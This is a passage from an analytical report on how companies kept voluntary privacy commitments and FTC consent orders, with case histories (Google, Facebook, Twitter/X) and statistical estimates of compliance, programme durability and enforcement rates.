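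The ban on misrepresentation exposes a company to fines for later false statements about privacy. Inflation adjustments raised the maximum fine per violation from the $11,000 that GeoCities faced to more than $53,000 by 2025, but the maximum is a poor predictor of the actual fine. If the FTC had counted each of the 140 million users in Twitter's second case as a violation, the maximum would have been trillions of dollars. Twitter paid $150 million, or about $1.07 per user.

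An order also covers only what the two sides wrote into it. A commentary published by the IAPP (2018), an association of privacy professionals, describes these orders as contracts that skilled lawyers negotiate in private, with each clause worded to limit the company's liability. A company's next privacy failure often falls outside its first settlement, so the FTC has to start again. The commentary suggests that companies may get more than the one free violation people often say they get.

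### How often did orders lead to fines?

The FTC brought 91 online privacy cases between 1998 and April 2018, and 49 of them (54%) ended without payment. The rest include cases under the children's privacy law, which lets the agency seek a fine for a first violation. By April 2018, only two companies had paid a penalty for breaking an earlier FTC order on adult users' privacy.

One was Google, and the other was Upromise, a rewards service that helped people save for college. Upromise's browser toolbar had collected people's browsing data, including passwords, and sent some of it without encryption. Under a 2012 order, Upromise had to explain its data collection clearly and get outside assessments of its toolbar. The FTC later alleged that it had done neither properly, and Upromise paid $500,000 in 2017.

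Uber avoided a fine because it was not yet under a final FTC order when it disclosed a major breach. In August 2017, it agreed to settle FTC charges about employees' access to riders' data and an earlier security breach. Three months later, Uber revealed that hackers had taken data on millions of users in 2016, during the FTC's investigation, and that it had paid the hackers and kept the breach secret for a year. The FTC withdrew the settlement, which was still only a proposal, and wrote a stricter one under which Uber could be fined for failing to report future breaches.

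Facebook and Twitter have since joined Google and Upromise, bringing the total to at least four. This count depends on definitions and leaves out LifeLock, an identity-protection company that paid $100 million in 2015 to settle charges that it had violated a court order on data security and advertising.

Two penalties after 91 cases, or about 2%, is a poor measure of how many companies broke their orders. Some orders were only months old in 2018, some cases never produced an order of this kind, and the FTC could find a violation only if it looked for one. The large platforms are a better test because many more people were watching them.

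| Company | Year of order | First allegation | Later penalty for breaking the order | Share of previous year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCities | 1999 | Disclosed members' answers to advertisers | None | – |
| Microsoft | 2002 | Overstated the security of its Passport sign-in service | None | – |
| Twitter | 2011 | Overstated its security | $150 million (2022) | 3% |
| Google | 2011 | Used Gmail data to start a social network | $22.5 million (2012) | 0.06% |
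| Facebook | 2012 | Shared information users had made private | $5 billion (2019) | 9% |
| Myspace | 2012 | Gave advertisers ID numbers that led to users' profiles | None | – |
| Snapchat | 2014 | Told users that their messages disappeared | None | – |

Three of the seven platforms (43%) paid a penalty, or three of five if we count only orders from 2011 onward. Which platforms count as "very large" is a matter of judgment, and with so few of them, one more case would change the rate a lot. The four that paid nothing may not all have complied. GeoCities and Myspace lost most of their users, so the FTC had less reason to check on them. In January 2025 the agency referred a complaint about Snapchat's AI chatbot to the Justice Department, but it has not announced that the company broke its 2014 order.

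### Google's ten months

The FTC's order against Google followed the launch of Buzz, a social network that Google built in 2010 from Gmail users' accounts. In some cases Buzz showed the public whom a person emailed most. The order became final in October 2011.

By February 2012, Google was already in trouble again, this time for getting around cookie blocking in Apple's Safari browser. Safari blocked most cookies from outside advertisers by default, and a Google help page told Safari users that this had the same effect as opting out of Google's targeted ads. But Safari made an exception when a user submitted a form. Google's advertising code submitted an invisible form, and Safari then accepted Google's cookies. Jonathan Mayer, the Stanford student who had tested the advertising industry's opt-outs, discovered the workaround.

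The FTC alleged that the help page broke the order's ban on misrepresentation. It also pointed out that Google claimed to follow the Network Advertising Initiative's code, which required members to disclose how they collected data. So the order let the FTC fine Google for breaching a voluntary industry code, which it could not have done to a member that wasn't under an order.

In August 2012, Google paid $22.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. The fine was then the largest for breaking an FTC order, but Google earned that much in about five hours. Google said the help page dated from 2009, before both the order and a change in how Safari handled cookies. That makes carelessness more plausible than a deliberate lie, although a company with a new privacy programme should have checked its old promises.

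### Facebook's second chance

Facebook agreed to its first order after the FTC charged that it had let outside companies and the public see information it had told users was private. The order took effect in 2012. In March 2018, newspapers reported that an app developer had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The FTC opened an investigation that month.

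The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* summarises what the agency alleged the following year. Facebook had promised to stop giving apps data about their users' friends, but many developers kept their access. Facebook was more lenient with developers who broke its rules if they brought in a lot of revenue. It implied that facial recognition was off until users turned it on, but it was on by default for some users. It also asked for phone numbers for a security feature without saying that it would use them for advertising, which the FTC alleged was a separate deception.

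Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a much more detailed order. The order required it to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch, supervise outside apps more closely, and report incidents that compromised the data of 500 or more users. The FTC commissioners approved the settlement in July 2019 by three votes to two.

The majority thought they had won more than a court would have given them. The fine was almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty worldwide. A lawsuit might have taken years, with Facebook's practices unchanged in the meantime, and a judge was unlikely to reorganise the company. The settlement created an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and required Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally every quarter.

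The two dissenters, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, thought the settlement neither fixed the causes of the violations nor deterred new ones. Chopra objected that it largely preserved Facebook's advertising business and therefore its reasons for collecting the data. Slaughter would have preferred to sue both the company and Zuckerberg.

The majority was probably right about what a court would do, but the dissenters had a good point about deterrence. The $5 billion fine was roughly a month of Facebook's revenue. The company's share price rose on the day newspapers reported the fine, although investors already expected about that amount. Timothy Kelly, the federal judge who reviewed the settlement, rejected complaints that it was too lenient but warned that further violations could bring a harsher penalty.

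### Who may rewrite the order?

In May 2023, three years after the new order took effect, the FTC said it had reason to believe that Facebook, by then called Meta, had broken it. It cited an outside assessor who had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme between October 2020 and April 2021. It also alleged that Meta had misled users about which apps could still receive their data, and that its Messenger Kids app had let children talk to people their parents hadn't approved.

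This time the FTC proposed changing the order instead of seeking another fine. Meta would face strict limits on using data from children and teenagers. It also couldn't release any new or modified product until an assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. That restriction would work much like a pause commitment, except that the company wouldn't decide when to resume.

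Meta (2024) replied that the FTC couldn't change the order without Meta's consent, and disputed the factual findings. Since then the argument has mostly been about who has authority over the 2020 settlement. In that settlement, Judge Kelly approved a short court order containing the fine, with the FTC's detailed privacy order attached.

- In November 2023, Kelly ruled that the attachment was not part of his court's order, so he had no power to stop the FTC from changing it.
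- In May 2025, an appeals court reversed him. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Facebook, Inc* (2025) held that the attachment was part of the court order, and told Kelly to consider Meta's arguments.
- In April 2026, the government asked Kelly to reject Meta's renewed motion. It argued that Meta had settled knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).
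- In November 2026, Meta's lawyer was still telling Kelly that his court had exclusive jurisdiction, as Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports.

More than three years after the FTC made its allegations, nobody has ruled on whether they are true. Meta's complaint is reasonable, because it paid $5 billion for a settlement with agreed terms, and a settlement is worth less to a company if the regulator can add to it later. But if Meta wins, the FTC will need a judge's agreement to strengthen the order, even when the company's own assessor finds the privacy programme inadequate.

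### Why the assessors missed so much

Facebook's first order also required outside assessments every two years, which the accounting firm PwC carried out. In its report for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Facebook had learned in December 2015, during that period, that the app developer had passed data to Cambridge Analytica.

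PwC's conclusion is easier to understand given that it came from an assessment, which the IAPP commentary distinguishes from an audit. An auditor measures a company against criteria set by somebody else, while the assessors in these cases certified that a company met a standard it had set for itself. Megan Gray, who had worked at the FTC, criticised the process as circular in a 2018 white paper, because an assessor could certify that a company's privacy programme was reasonable by relying on the company's own assertion that it was.

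Suppose a social network has a written rule that staff will vet every outside app. An assessor asks managers how the vetting works, looks at a sample of completed forms, and reports that the control is effective. Every statement in the report may be true even though nobody has checked what the apps did with the data.

Sometimes an assessor noticed a problem and it made no difference. The IAPP commentary cites a *New York Times* report that Facebook had failed to police how its partners handled users' data. An assessor working under the order had found this problem and dismissed it. Outsiders were unlikely to catch such mistakes, because the FTC didn't publish the assessments and people who requested copies received heavily redacted ones.

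Twitter's first order had a narrower scope, which caused a different problem. It required assessors to examine the security programme, so an assessor could have thoroughly checked whether hackers could get in without ever looking at how the advertising department used people's data. From May 2013 to September 2019, while under the order, Twitter used phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for account security to target them with advertising. The public learned about this in October 2019 because Twitter disclosed it.

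The FTC has since tried to make assessments harder to pass. Under Twitter's 2022 order, the agency must approve the assessor, who must test how well each part of the privacy and security programmes works and identify any gaps. The critical 2021 report on Meta's programme is some evidence that such changes help.

They may also have created a new problem. Ernst & Young, Twitter's assessor after the 2022 order, resigned in early 2023. One of its partners, David Roque, later testified that he felt the FTC was trying to influence the result before the work had started. Given what happened at Facebook, the agency had good reason to specify which tests it wanted. But if its staff also made clear which findings they expected, as X (formerly Twitter) says, the assessor was under pressure from the regulator as well as the client.

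### X asks the FTC to end its order

Twitter settled the phone-number case in May 2022 by paying $150 million and accepting a new order that runs until 2042. The commissioners approved the settlement 4–0. The two Republican commissioners called it an "excellent settlement", according to the office of Senator Markey, one of three senators who later wrote to the FTC about the case.

Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter a month before the new order and completed the purchase five months after it. In July 2023 the company, which he renamed X, asked a court to end the order. The Justice Department called the request meritless, citing mass layoffs, rushed product launches and the departure of privacy and security executives, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026). The request failed, and in May 2026 X asked the FTC itself to cancel the order, or at least to end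 it in 2026.

X argues first that the company that broke its promises no longer exists, because the old board and the executives and engineers responsible have left. This is a strange argument, because some of those departures worried the Justice Department. Roque testified that the entire internal audit team had left too. The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026), which opposes the petition, adds that orders normally survive a change of owner, since otherwise a company could escape one by selling itself.

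X has better evidence about its conduct since then. A second firm, FTI Consulting, has completed two assessments, and according to X, the latest found no material noncompliance. That is some evidence of compliance, especially from an assessor the FTC approved, but Facebook also had clean assessments. X has also answered more than 200 demand letters from the FTC, and it puts the cost of the order so far at almost $17 million, or about $4 million a year.

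X also says that a California appeals court has undermined the original case. Users had sued over the same conduct, and in January 2026 the court held that Twitter's privacy policy had clearly told them the company might use their contact details for advertising. The state's supreme court has agreed to review whether the users had the right to sue. The ruling helps X, but it doesn't settle whether Twitter deceived people under federal law. Someone who enters a phone number on a page about account security could easily be misled, whatever a separate policy says.

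The petition's most serious complaint concerns free speech. In December 2022, FTC staff used the order to demand the names of journalists X had given access to internal documents. X sees this as political intimidation. The California agency describes it as an inquiry into whether X had improperly shared users' personal information, which would be a legitimate use of a privacy order. Even so, a 20-year power to demand documents could be abused, and the FTC could reduce that risk by narrowing the power without cancelling the whole order.

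Finally, X says that the order diverts engineers from artificial intelligence. But $4 million a year seems unlikely to make much difference to a group of companies that includes xAI.

Commenters disagreed about the petition. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, saw merit in many of X's arguments, and MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reports that a coalition of 12 states led by Iowa supported the petition. The privacy group EPIC and its allies argued that X's current leadership is a reason to continue oversight. The FTC (2026) took comments until 2 July and said that the commissioners would then vote. No result had been reported by early December.

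### Orders the FTC has already cancelled

The California agency calls it "unprecedented" to terminate an order, particularly a recent one against a repeat offender. The agency may be right about repeat offenders, but the FTC has recently cancelled several orders that were newer than X's.

One was against Rytr, which sells an AI writing service. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr's tool could produce fake customer reviews in bulk, and Rytr agreed to stop offering a service for writing reviews. The order became final on 16 December 2024, and the commissioners set it aside on 22 December 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the White House's AI Action Plan, under which the FTC must review all its orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

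The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also gives a legal reason. In the original complaint, the FTC said that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it never alleged that anyone had published a false one. That is a real weakness in the case. But the evidence hadn't changed since 2024, whereas the commission was now chaired by Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the order.

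In July 2025 the FTC also cancelled two merger orders that had kept oil executives off the boards of Chevron and ExxonMobil, less than a year after making them final. None of these three orders concerned privacy, and none of the companies had broken an earlier order, so the cases are only loosely comparable with X's. But they show that a 20-year term isn't a reliable estimate of how long an order will last. The president's influence over the agency has also grown since the *Slaughter* ruling in June 2026.

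Swift (2026) writes in *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders* that other large technology companies would probably ask for the same treatment if X succeeds. X says that releasing it from its order wouldn't require the FTC to reconsider Meta's, because Meta's alleged conduct was much worse and Twitter had disclosed its own mistake. Villafranco (2026), writing for the law firm Kelley Drye in *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, argues more broadly that the FTC hasn't properly reconsidered its standard 20-year term in decades. A shorter standard term would at least apply to every company, including those without the money or political connections to seek an exception.

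## What rates of compliance, drift and enforcement do the privacy cases give?

When someone checked whether companies kept their privacy promises, compliance ranged from almost zero to more than 90%. Of eight industry programmes, four ended within about four years and three are still running after 16 years or more. Penalties were rare for most companies, but three of the seven very large platforms under FTC orders eventually paid one.

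| Case | Who was bound | What was counted | Compliance found | Years to first major weakening | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five early codes (1997–2000) | Member companies | No public audit | Unknown | 3½ (median) | None found |
| TRUSTe's promise to review members (1997) | TRUSTe | Yearly reviews completed | Over 90% | 9 | $200,000 |
| P3P (2002) | Websites with a compact policy | Policies without a detectable error | 66% | 4 | None by 2010 |
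| Revived NAI code (2008) | 66 members in early 2011 | Privacy policies with the required details | 83% | 15 | One member by early 2012 |
| DAA code (2010) | Websites and advertising companies | Pages with a notice in summer 2011 | 50% | None found in 16 | Few known |
| Do Not Track pledge (2012) | DAA members | Pledge carried out | None found | 1½ | None |
| Safe Harbor (2000) | 1,571 companies | Basic membership terms | 22–41% | None found in 15 | 39 FTC actions |
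| Privacy Shield (2016) | Member companies | No comparable audit | Unknown | None found in 4 | 21 FTC actions by 2019 |
| FTC orders (from 1999) | Seven large platforms | No full count of breaches | Unknown | None found | Three platforms |
| Global Privacy Control (law from 2023) | Websites, many of them under California law | Opt-outs recorded | 47% | None found | Five companies |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. TRUSTe started skipping some yearly reviews in 2006, which is drift through lapsed upkeep. It still did most of them, so someone else could reasonably say that its promise never weakened. The date for Do Not Track is when the DAA left the talks without fulfilling its pledge. Global Privacy Control is included only for comparison, since California law requires many companies to honour it.

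### How likely is a code to end within two years?

The simplest estimate of *r*, the yearly rate at which programmes end, is the number that ended divided by the total years they ran. The five early codes lasted about 4, 3½, 8, 3 and 2 years, which makes five endings in 20.5 years, or 0.244 a year. If the risk is the same every year, the chance that a programme ends within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*), or 39% for two years.

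But those five come from a history called *Many Failures*, and at least three other programmes are still going:

- TRUSTe has offered its seal since about June 1997, according to JD Supra. Its successor still sells certificates under the old name, which TrustArc's *TRUSTe Data Privacy Certification Standards* lists.
- The revived NAI code dates from 2008, and the NAI was finishing its latest round of member reviews this spring.
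- The DAA's programme began in 2010. In March 2026 its watchdog got Audiomob, a London company that puts audio ads in mobile games, to add a missing link to an opt-out, according to BBB National Programs' *Privacy Watchdog Ensures Audiomob Adheres to Digital Advertising Privacy Best Practices* (2026).

These three add about 63.5 years and no endings. Statisticians call such cases censored, because all we know about their lifespans is a minimum.

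| Cases included | Endings | Years observed | Endings per year | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five early codes | 5 | 20.5 | 0.24 | 39% |
| The same five, plus three still running | 5 | 84 | 0.06 | 11% |
| All eight, with the NAI as one unbroken programme | 4 | 90 | 0.04 | 9% |
| All eight, plus the National Advertising Review Board | 5 | 139 | 0.04 | 7% |

The National Advertising Review Board hears appeals over misleading American ads, and BBB National Programs dates it to 1971. A forecaster could defend including it even though it has nothing to do with privacy, because it is also a case of American companies policing their own advertising. Including it lowers the estimate from 11% to 7%. Every row uses the same formula, so nearly all of the difference between a 39% forecast and a 7% forecast comes from the choice of cases for the reference class.

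These estimates also rest on only five endings. With the usual 95% interval for so small a count, the two-year chance of an ending is 15–68% for the early codes alone and 4–24% for all eight programmes.

We can test the pessimistic rate on the revived NAI, which wasn't used to calculate it. Applied in 2008, that rate of 0.244 a year would have given the revived NAI about a 1% chance of still existing today. It does still exist, so the early record was badly wrong about its survival. The World Privacy Forum wrote in 2011 that the revival followed the earlier pattern "so far", but added that nobody could judge the new effort fairly until the pressure for privacy rules had faded.

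The optimistic rate of 0.06 endings per programme per year treats the risk as constant, which it evidently isn't. At that rate, about 21% of programmes should end within four years, but four of the eight did. Three-quarters of the total years come from the three survivors, mostly from after they were well established. For a new code, it seems safer to use the plain counts of one ending in eight within about two years and four in eight within about four.

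### When an organisation outlives its promises

The NAI has survived but dropped the nationwide opt-out that made its code worth having. The old code prescribed a specific opt-out tool that covered all members, while the new framework lets each member choose its own method, according to IAPP's *Inside NAI's new Self-Regulatory Framework*. The NAI's president, Leigh Freund, said there that the yearly review "will feel different" but is "no less rigorous". That may be true, but members now have less to be reviewed against.

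TRUSTe has changed even more. It became a for-profit company in 2008, and the FTC later alleged that it had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. The company, now called TrustArc, issues certificates on subjects far from the original website seal, such as cross-border data transfers and "Responsible AI", so it is hard to say whether this is the same programme that started in 1997.

A forecaster who cares about the promise should therefore count major weakenings instead of closures. The five early codes still provide five events in a combined 20.5 years. The NAI adds one after 15 years, TRUSTe adds one after nine, and the DAA adds none in 16. That makes seven events in 60.5 years, which gives a 21% chance of a major weakening within two years, compared with 11% for closure. If TRUSTe's skipped reviews don't count as major, the chance of a major weakening is 14%.

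This count should also include the Do Not Track pledge, although it never had its own organisation that could close. With it, two of the nine commitments had weakened or ended within about two years, and five within about four.

Drift through loss of members looks slow by comparison, at least at the NAI today. The NAI kept 92% of its members in the 2025 review cycle, gained four new ones, and attributes most of the losses to industry mergers.

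### Why an average compliance rate would mislead

Compliance averages 55% across the six voluntary cases that have a figure, using the lenient count for Safe Harbor and zero for Do Not Track. Without Do Not Track, the average is 66%. Neither average means much, because they combine percentages of reviews, websites, companies and web pages, and because some requirements, such as naming a complaints body in a privacy policy, are much easier to meet than others, such as rebuilding an advertising system.

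Even a single audit can support more than one failure rate. In 2008 Galexia found 587 Safe Harbor entries without details of a dispute body, or 37% of the full list. But many of those companies had already failed an earlier test, and among the companies that had passed that test, 30% failed this one.

It also matters a lot who does the checking. The highest figures tend to come from the organisations that run the programmes:

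- The NAI's review of its members, then more than 80 companies, found a high degree of compliance, according to Inside Privacy's *Report Finds Advertising Companies Comply with Self-Regulatory Standards*.
- BBB National Programs reports that advertisers follow its recommendations in more than 90% of cases. This measures what companies do after the watchdog has caught them, which is a much easier test than whether they obeyed in the first place.
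- TRUSTe put its missed reviews at less than 10% of the total, according to Winston & Strawn's *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges*.

TRUSTe's figure is the most believable of these, because the number of sites it certified implies a similar rate. Outside audits of the NAI, the DAA, P3P and Safe Harbor gave figures between 22% and 83%.

The most useful compliance figures probably come from two studies of companies that had made a specific promise about tracking. Mayer's 2011 results suggest that about 23% of the NAI members that promised to stop tracking after an opt-out didn't. In 2025 Dawoud and colleagues found no fall in advertising cookies on 28% of the covered websites that promised to honour Global Privacy Control. Although the studies are 14 years apart and covered different companies, both suggest that around a quarter of companies broke a promise they had chosen to publish.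 Both rely on cookies, which are imperfect evidence, and the websites in the second study also had a legal duty to honour the signal. Even so, two rough figures that agree are more useful than a precise average of figures that aren't comparable.

### Is privacy unusual?

Voluntary promises might work worse in privacy than elsewhere, in which case the privacy record would be a poor guide to other fields. The largest comparison available is *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), a study by the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity, of 161 voluntary schemes. Its researchers searched the web for schemes on subjects from energy efficiency to advertising standards, then collected whatever progress reports, press coverage and academic papers they could find. They scored each scheme on whether it met its targets, how ambitious the targets were and how many companies joined.

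A scheme scored "low" on meeting targets if it met no more than half of them, or if no more than half of its participants complied. A result of 51% to 75% was "medium", and anything higher was "high". Most of the six voluntary privacy cases had no numerical targets, but the same cut-offs can be applied to them.

| Score for meeting targets | RSPB's schemes | Six voluntary privacy cases |
|---|---|---|
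| Low | 64% | 3 (50%) |
| Medium | 13% | 1 (17%) |
| High | 23% | 2 (33%) |

Six cases are too few to show that privacy did better than the rest, but its record doesn't look unusually bad. Schemes run by industry alone scored low more often than those with government involvement (73% against 60%), although that gap could be chance. The difference between subjects was much clearer, with 88% of non-environmental schemes scoring low, compared with 53% of environmental ones. If non-environmental schemes are the right comparison for privacy, these six cases look better than normal.

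The RSPB campaigns for environmental regulation, so it had a reason to find that voluntary schemes fail. It also did not formally check the quality of its sources, some of which were companies' own reports, which would tend to make schemes look better. But its general conclusion is similar to that of the OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, which found the environmental effectiveness of such schemes "often questionable".

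The RSPB study also gives an example of high compliance with little effect. Large food companies promised to limit their advertising to children, and monitoring commissioned by their own alliance found that they complied more than 90% of the time. But children saw only slightly fewer ads for unhealthy products. Many smaller companies had never joined, and the pledges typically counted a programme as children's television only if at least 35–50% of its audience was under 12.

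The spread between companies is also wide in AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on public evidence that they had kept their 2023 promises, and the scores ranged from 13% to 83%.

### How often did a broken promise lead to a penalty?

A company that wasn't already under an order had a small chance of facing enforcement. The chance was at most 7% for the false claims of Safe Harbor membership that Connolly counted in 2013, and very roughly one in 80 over four years for ignoring browser signals in California.

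The DAA's watchdog seems to be bringing fewer cases than the dozen or so a year it averaged up to 2021. BBB National Programs' *Final Decision* (2026) on Audiomob is number 147. If the numbering continues from the 120 or more cases brought by 2021, the watchdog has brought fewer than 30 in the roughly five years since, or about five a year.

Companies already under an FTC order faced a higher risk of a penalty, but how much higher depends on which cases or companies are counted. There had been two penalties by April 2018, equal to 4% of the 49 online privacy cases that had ended without payment by then. Adding the later fines against Facebook and Twitter raises the rate for the same group of cases to 8%. For the seven very large platforms, the rate is three in seven, or 43%.

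A sample of seven needs a wide margin of error. One simple method adds two imaginary platforms that paid and two that didn't, which stops a tiny sample from producing an overconfident answer. The steps are:

1. Three out of seven becomes five out of 11, or 0.45.
2. The standard error is the square root of 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 11, which is 0.15.
3. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side, from roughly 16% to 75%.

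The same method gives 3–20% for the four penalties in 49 cases. The two intervals barely overlap, so the large platforms probably faced a higher risk of a penalty. They may have broken their orders more often, or people may have watched them more closely.

These rates also ignore how long each company was under order. Google paid a penalty ten months after its order, while Snapchat has been under one for 12 years. If the GeoCities and Microsoft orders ran for the usual 20 years, the seven platforms spent a combined total of about 85 years under order before a first penalty or the end of the count. Three penalties in 85 years is 3.5% a year, or a 16% chance of a penalty within five years. The same calculation using only the five orders from 2011 onward gives a 28% chance. Both estimates are higher than the 14% of platforms that actually paid within five years, which was only Google out of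 the seven.

### Which way the errors push

Critics did much of the checking, and they tend to look where they expect to find problems, which probably makes compliance look worse than it was for a typical promise. Supporters make the opposite error. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* argues that evaluators have tended to overstate how well voluntary programmes work, partly because companies choose whether to join. A company that already meets a code's rules has little to lose by joining, so high compliance among members may reflect who joined more than any effect of the code.

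Undetected breaches make compliance look higher than it is. They also make punishment look more likely than it is, because the number of penalties is well known but the number of violations is not. The 43% for large platforms is a rate per order, so it doesn't measure the chance that a particular breach will be punished.

Forgotten programmes could matter even more, since any programme still running is easy to find. If there were five forgotten programmes that each lasted two years, adding them to the eight known ones would raise the estimated chance of a programme ending in any two-year period from 11% to 19%.

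The overlap in companies and regulators makes the intervals too narrow, but it doesn't push the estimates up or down. If every pair of *n* cases has the same correlation ρ, the cases carry about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for the privacy cases, but even a modest 0.3 would make eight programmes equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

### Ranges to carry forward

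The starting points below are judgments based more on plain counts than on fitted rates. The compliance range leaves out the strict count for Safe Harbor, because that count's harshest tests were disputable. It also leaves out the Do Not Track pledge, because the DAA never began to carry it out. A forecaster who thinks a new promise is likely to go unimplemented, as Do Not Track did, should start much lower.

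| Question | Range | Starting point | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a company keep a specific published promise that outsiders can check? | 40–90% | 70–75% | Low to moderate: two studies agree, but both relied on cookies |
| Will a voluntary programme close within two years? | 5–40% | 15% | Low: the answer depends on which survivors count |
| Will a central promise weaken or end within two years? | 15–40% | 20–25% | Low: nine overlapping cases |
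| Will it weaken or end within four years? | 35–80% | 55% | Low to moderate: early codes and the wider set both show substantial drift |
| Will a very large platform under an FTC order pay for breaking it within five years? | 10–30% | 15–20% | Low: seven platforms and three penalties |
| Will a company not under an order face public enforcement within a few years of breaking a promise? | Under 10% | 2–5% | Moderate: federal and Californian figures are both low |

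## Which design features went with durability?

Privacy schemes tended to survive when members would lose something valuable by leaving. Companies complied more when a law required them to and someone enforced it. The evidence for other popular features, such as independent assessors and seats for outsiders on the governing body, is much weaker.

Durability can mean that a scheme survives, that its substance survives or that companies comply with it. Safe Harbor ran for 15 years although most members failed to meet its basic terms, and the NAI still exists but has dropped its nationwide opt-out. Evidence that a design feature predicts one kind of durability therefore isn't evidence that it predicts the others.

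The table shows which cases had each of eight features. Under "legal backstop", "partly" means that the FTC had only its general power to punish deception. For Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, the last column refers to the threat that Europe would withdraw its approval.

| Case | Legal backstop | Benefit lost on leaving | Outsiders can check | Independent assessor | Specific, dated promises | Non-industry seats | Cost to quitting | Threat of a law |
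|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four early trade-group codes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Faded |
| BBBOnline seal | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Faded |
| TRUSTe seal | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Faded |
| P3P | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Faded |
| Revived NAI code | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Varied |
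| DAA code | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Varied |
| Do Not Track pledge | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Faded |
| Safe Harbor | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Government-run | Yes | Late |
| Privacy Shield | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Government-run | Yes | Yes |
| FTC orders | Yes | – | No | Partly | Yes | Government-run | Yes | – |
| Global Privacy Control | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | Yes | Government-run | Yes | – |

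Some entries are debatable. The DAA gets a "partly" for benefits because some advertisers wanted its notices on their ads, and TRUSTe gets a "partly" for non-industry seats because two non-profits founded it.

### A legal backstop

The comparison between Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control is the closest thing here to an experiment. Both are one-line browser signals, but only Global Privacy Control is backed by California law. On the same websites, it removed about five times as many advertising cookies as Do Not Track.

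Safe Harbor helps test that result because regulators didn't use its backstop until 2009. If the risk of punishment matters, members should have done better once regulators began to act. The World Privacy Forum reports that in April 2010, Germany's state privacy regulators told German companies to verify for themselves that American recipients complied.

Between 2008 and 2013, false claims of membership, which the FTC pursued, became slightly less common. The FTC mostly did not pursue members that gave no details of a dispute body, and their share barely changed. The FTC's ten cases in five years may have been too few to worry thousands of companies.

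Marotta-Wurgler (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies*, found similar problems in policies collected mostly in 2013, after the FTC had started bringing cases. Two law students read each of 249 policies from social networks, dating sites, cloud services and four other markets. The 47 policies that claimed to follow Safe Harbor met, on average, 30% of 19 terms the scheme required, and the best met 58%. Policies that made no such claim met 18%, only about two terms fewer.

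These figures describe the text of the policies, not what companies did. But Safe Harbor was mostly about disclosure, so a missing term was often itself a breach. Marotta-Wurgler also cites interviews by Bamberger and Mulligan, who reported that the FTC's Safe Harbor cases had led companies to hire privacy staff. Both findings could be right, since a company can hire a privacy officer and still have a poor policy.

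Rubinstein arranges schemes on a spectrum from purely voluntary codes to direct regulation. Safe Harbor should have been well towards the regulated end, because governments wrote the rules and the FTC could enforce them. But he thought the monitoring was so weak that Safe Harbor was more like a voluntary code in practice.

His strongest example is COPPA, the 1998 law on children's websites. It lets an industry group write its own guidelines, provided they protect children at least as well as the law does and include independent checks. The FTC approves the guidelines after public comment, and a company that follows them counts as complying with the law. Lawyers call this co-regulation, because government and industry share the work of writing and enforcing the rules.

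One of the approved groups, the Children's Advertising Review Unit, reported on almost 200 cases between 2000 and 2008, and in every case the company agreed to change its practices. The FTC brought only 15 children's privacy cases over roughly the same period. One company that the group referred to the FTC paid $400,000.

This is a good record for a watchdog, but it isn't much evidence that members keep their promises. The group had about ten members and monitored children's websites in general, so most of its cases probably concerned companies that had never joined. Hirsch's *The Law and Policy of Online Privacy* describes a broader European version, in which trade groups draft codes under a general privacy law and regulators approve them. Hirsch thought it was too early to tell whether supporters or critics of co-regulation were right.

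Public authorities also seem to protect a scheme's substance by taking away its members' power to rewrite it. Companies couldn't change the terms of Safe Harbor, Privacy Shield, the large platforms' FTC orders or Global Privacy Control by themselves, and none of these had a major weakening. Among the codes that industry controlled, only the DAA's has avoided a major weakening. Governments can weaken promises too, as the FTC did when it cancelled several recent orders. But control over the text may matter more for drift than any of the eight features in the table, and AI companies revise their own frameworks.

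### Something to lose by leaving

The seals and the early trade-group codes make a fair comparison because they started within three years of each other and the threat of a law faded for all of them at the same time. Both seals outlasted all four trade-group codes, probably because websites thought displaying a seal's logo would attract customers.

Safe Harbor gave companies access to European data, which was worth more to them than a logo, and it kept growing through years of unfavorable audits. P3P offered a smaller benefit of the same kind, getting websites' cookies past Internet Explorer, and it stayed in use after its working group ended.

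The benefit of joining has to be something a company can't get otherwise. Fewer than 100 companies had joined the approved children's privacy programmes when Rubinstein was writing, and he thought this was because members had to meet almost the same requirements as non-members while also paying to belong. Trade associations have a similar problem because, as Nash points out, companies can get many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining.

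A valuable benefit doesn't seem to improve compliance and may worsen it, because it attracts companies that want the benefit without the duties. Edelman found this adverse selection among TRUSTe's members. Some of the faulty P3P policies also looked like deliberate attempts to get browsers to accept cookies.

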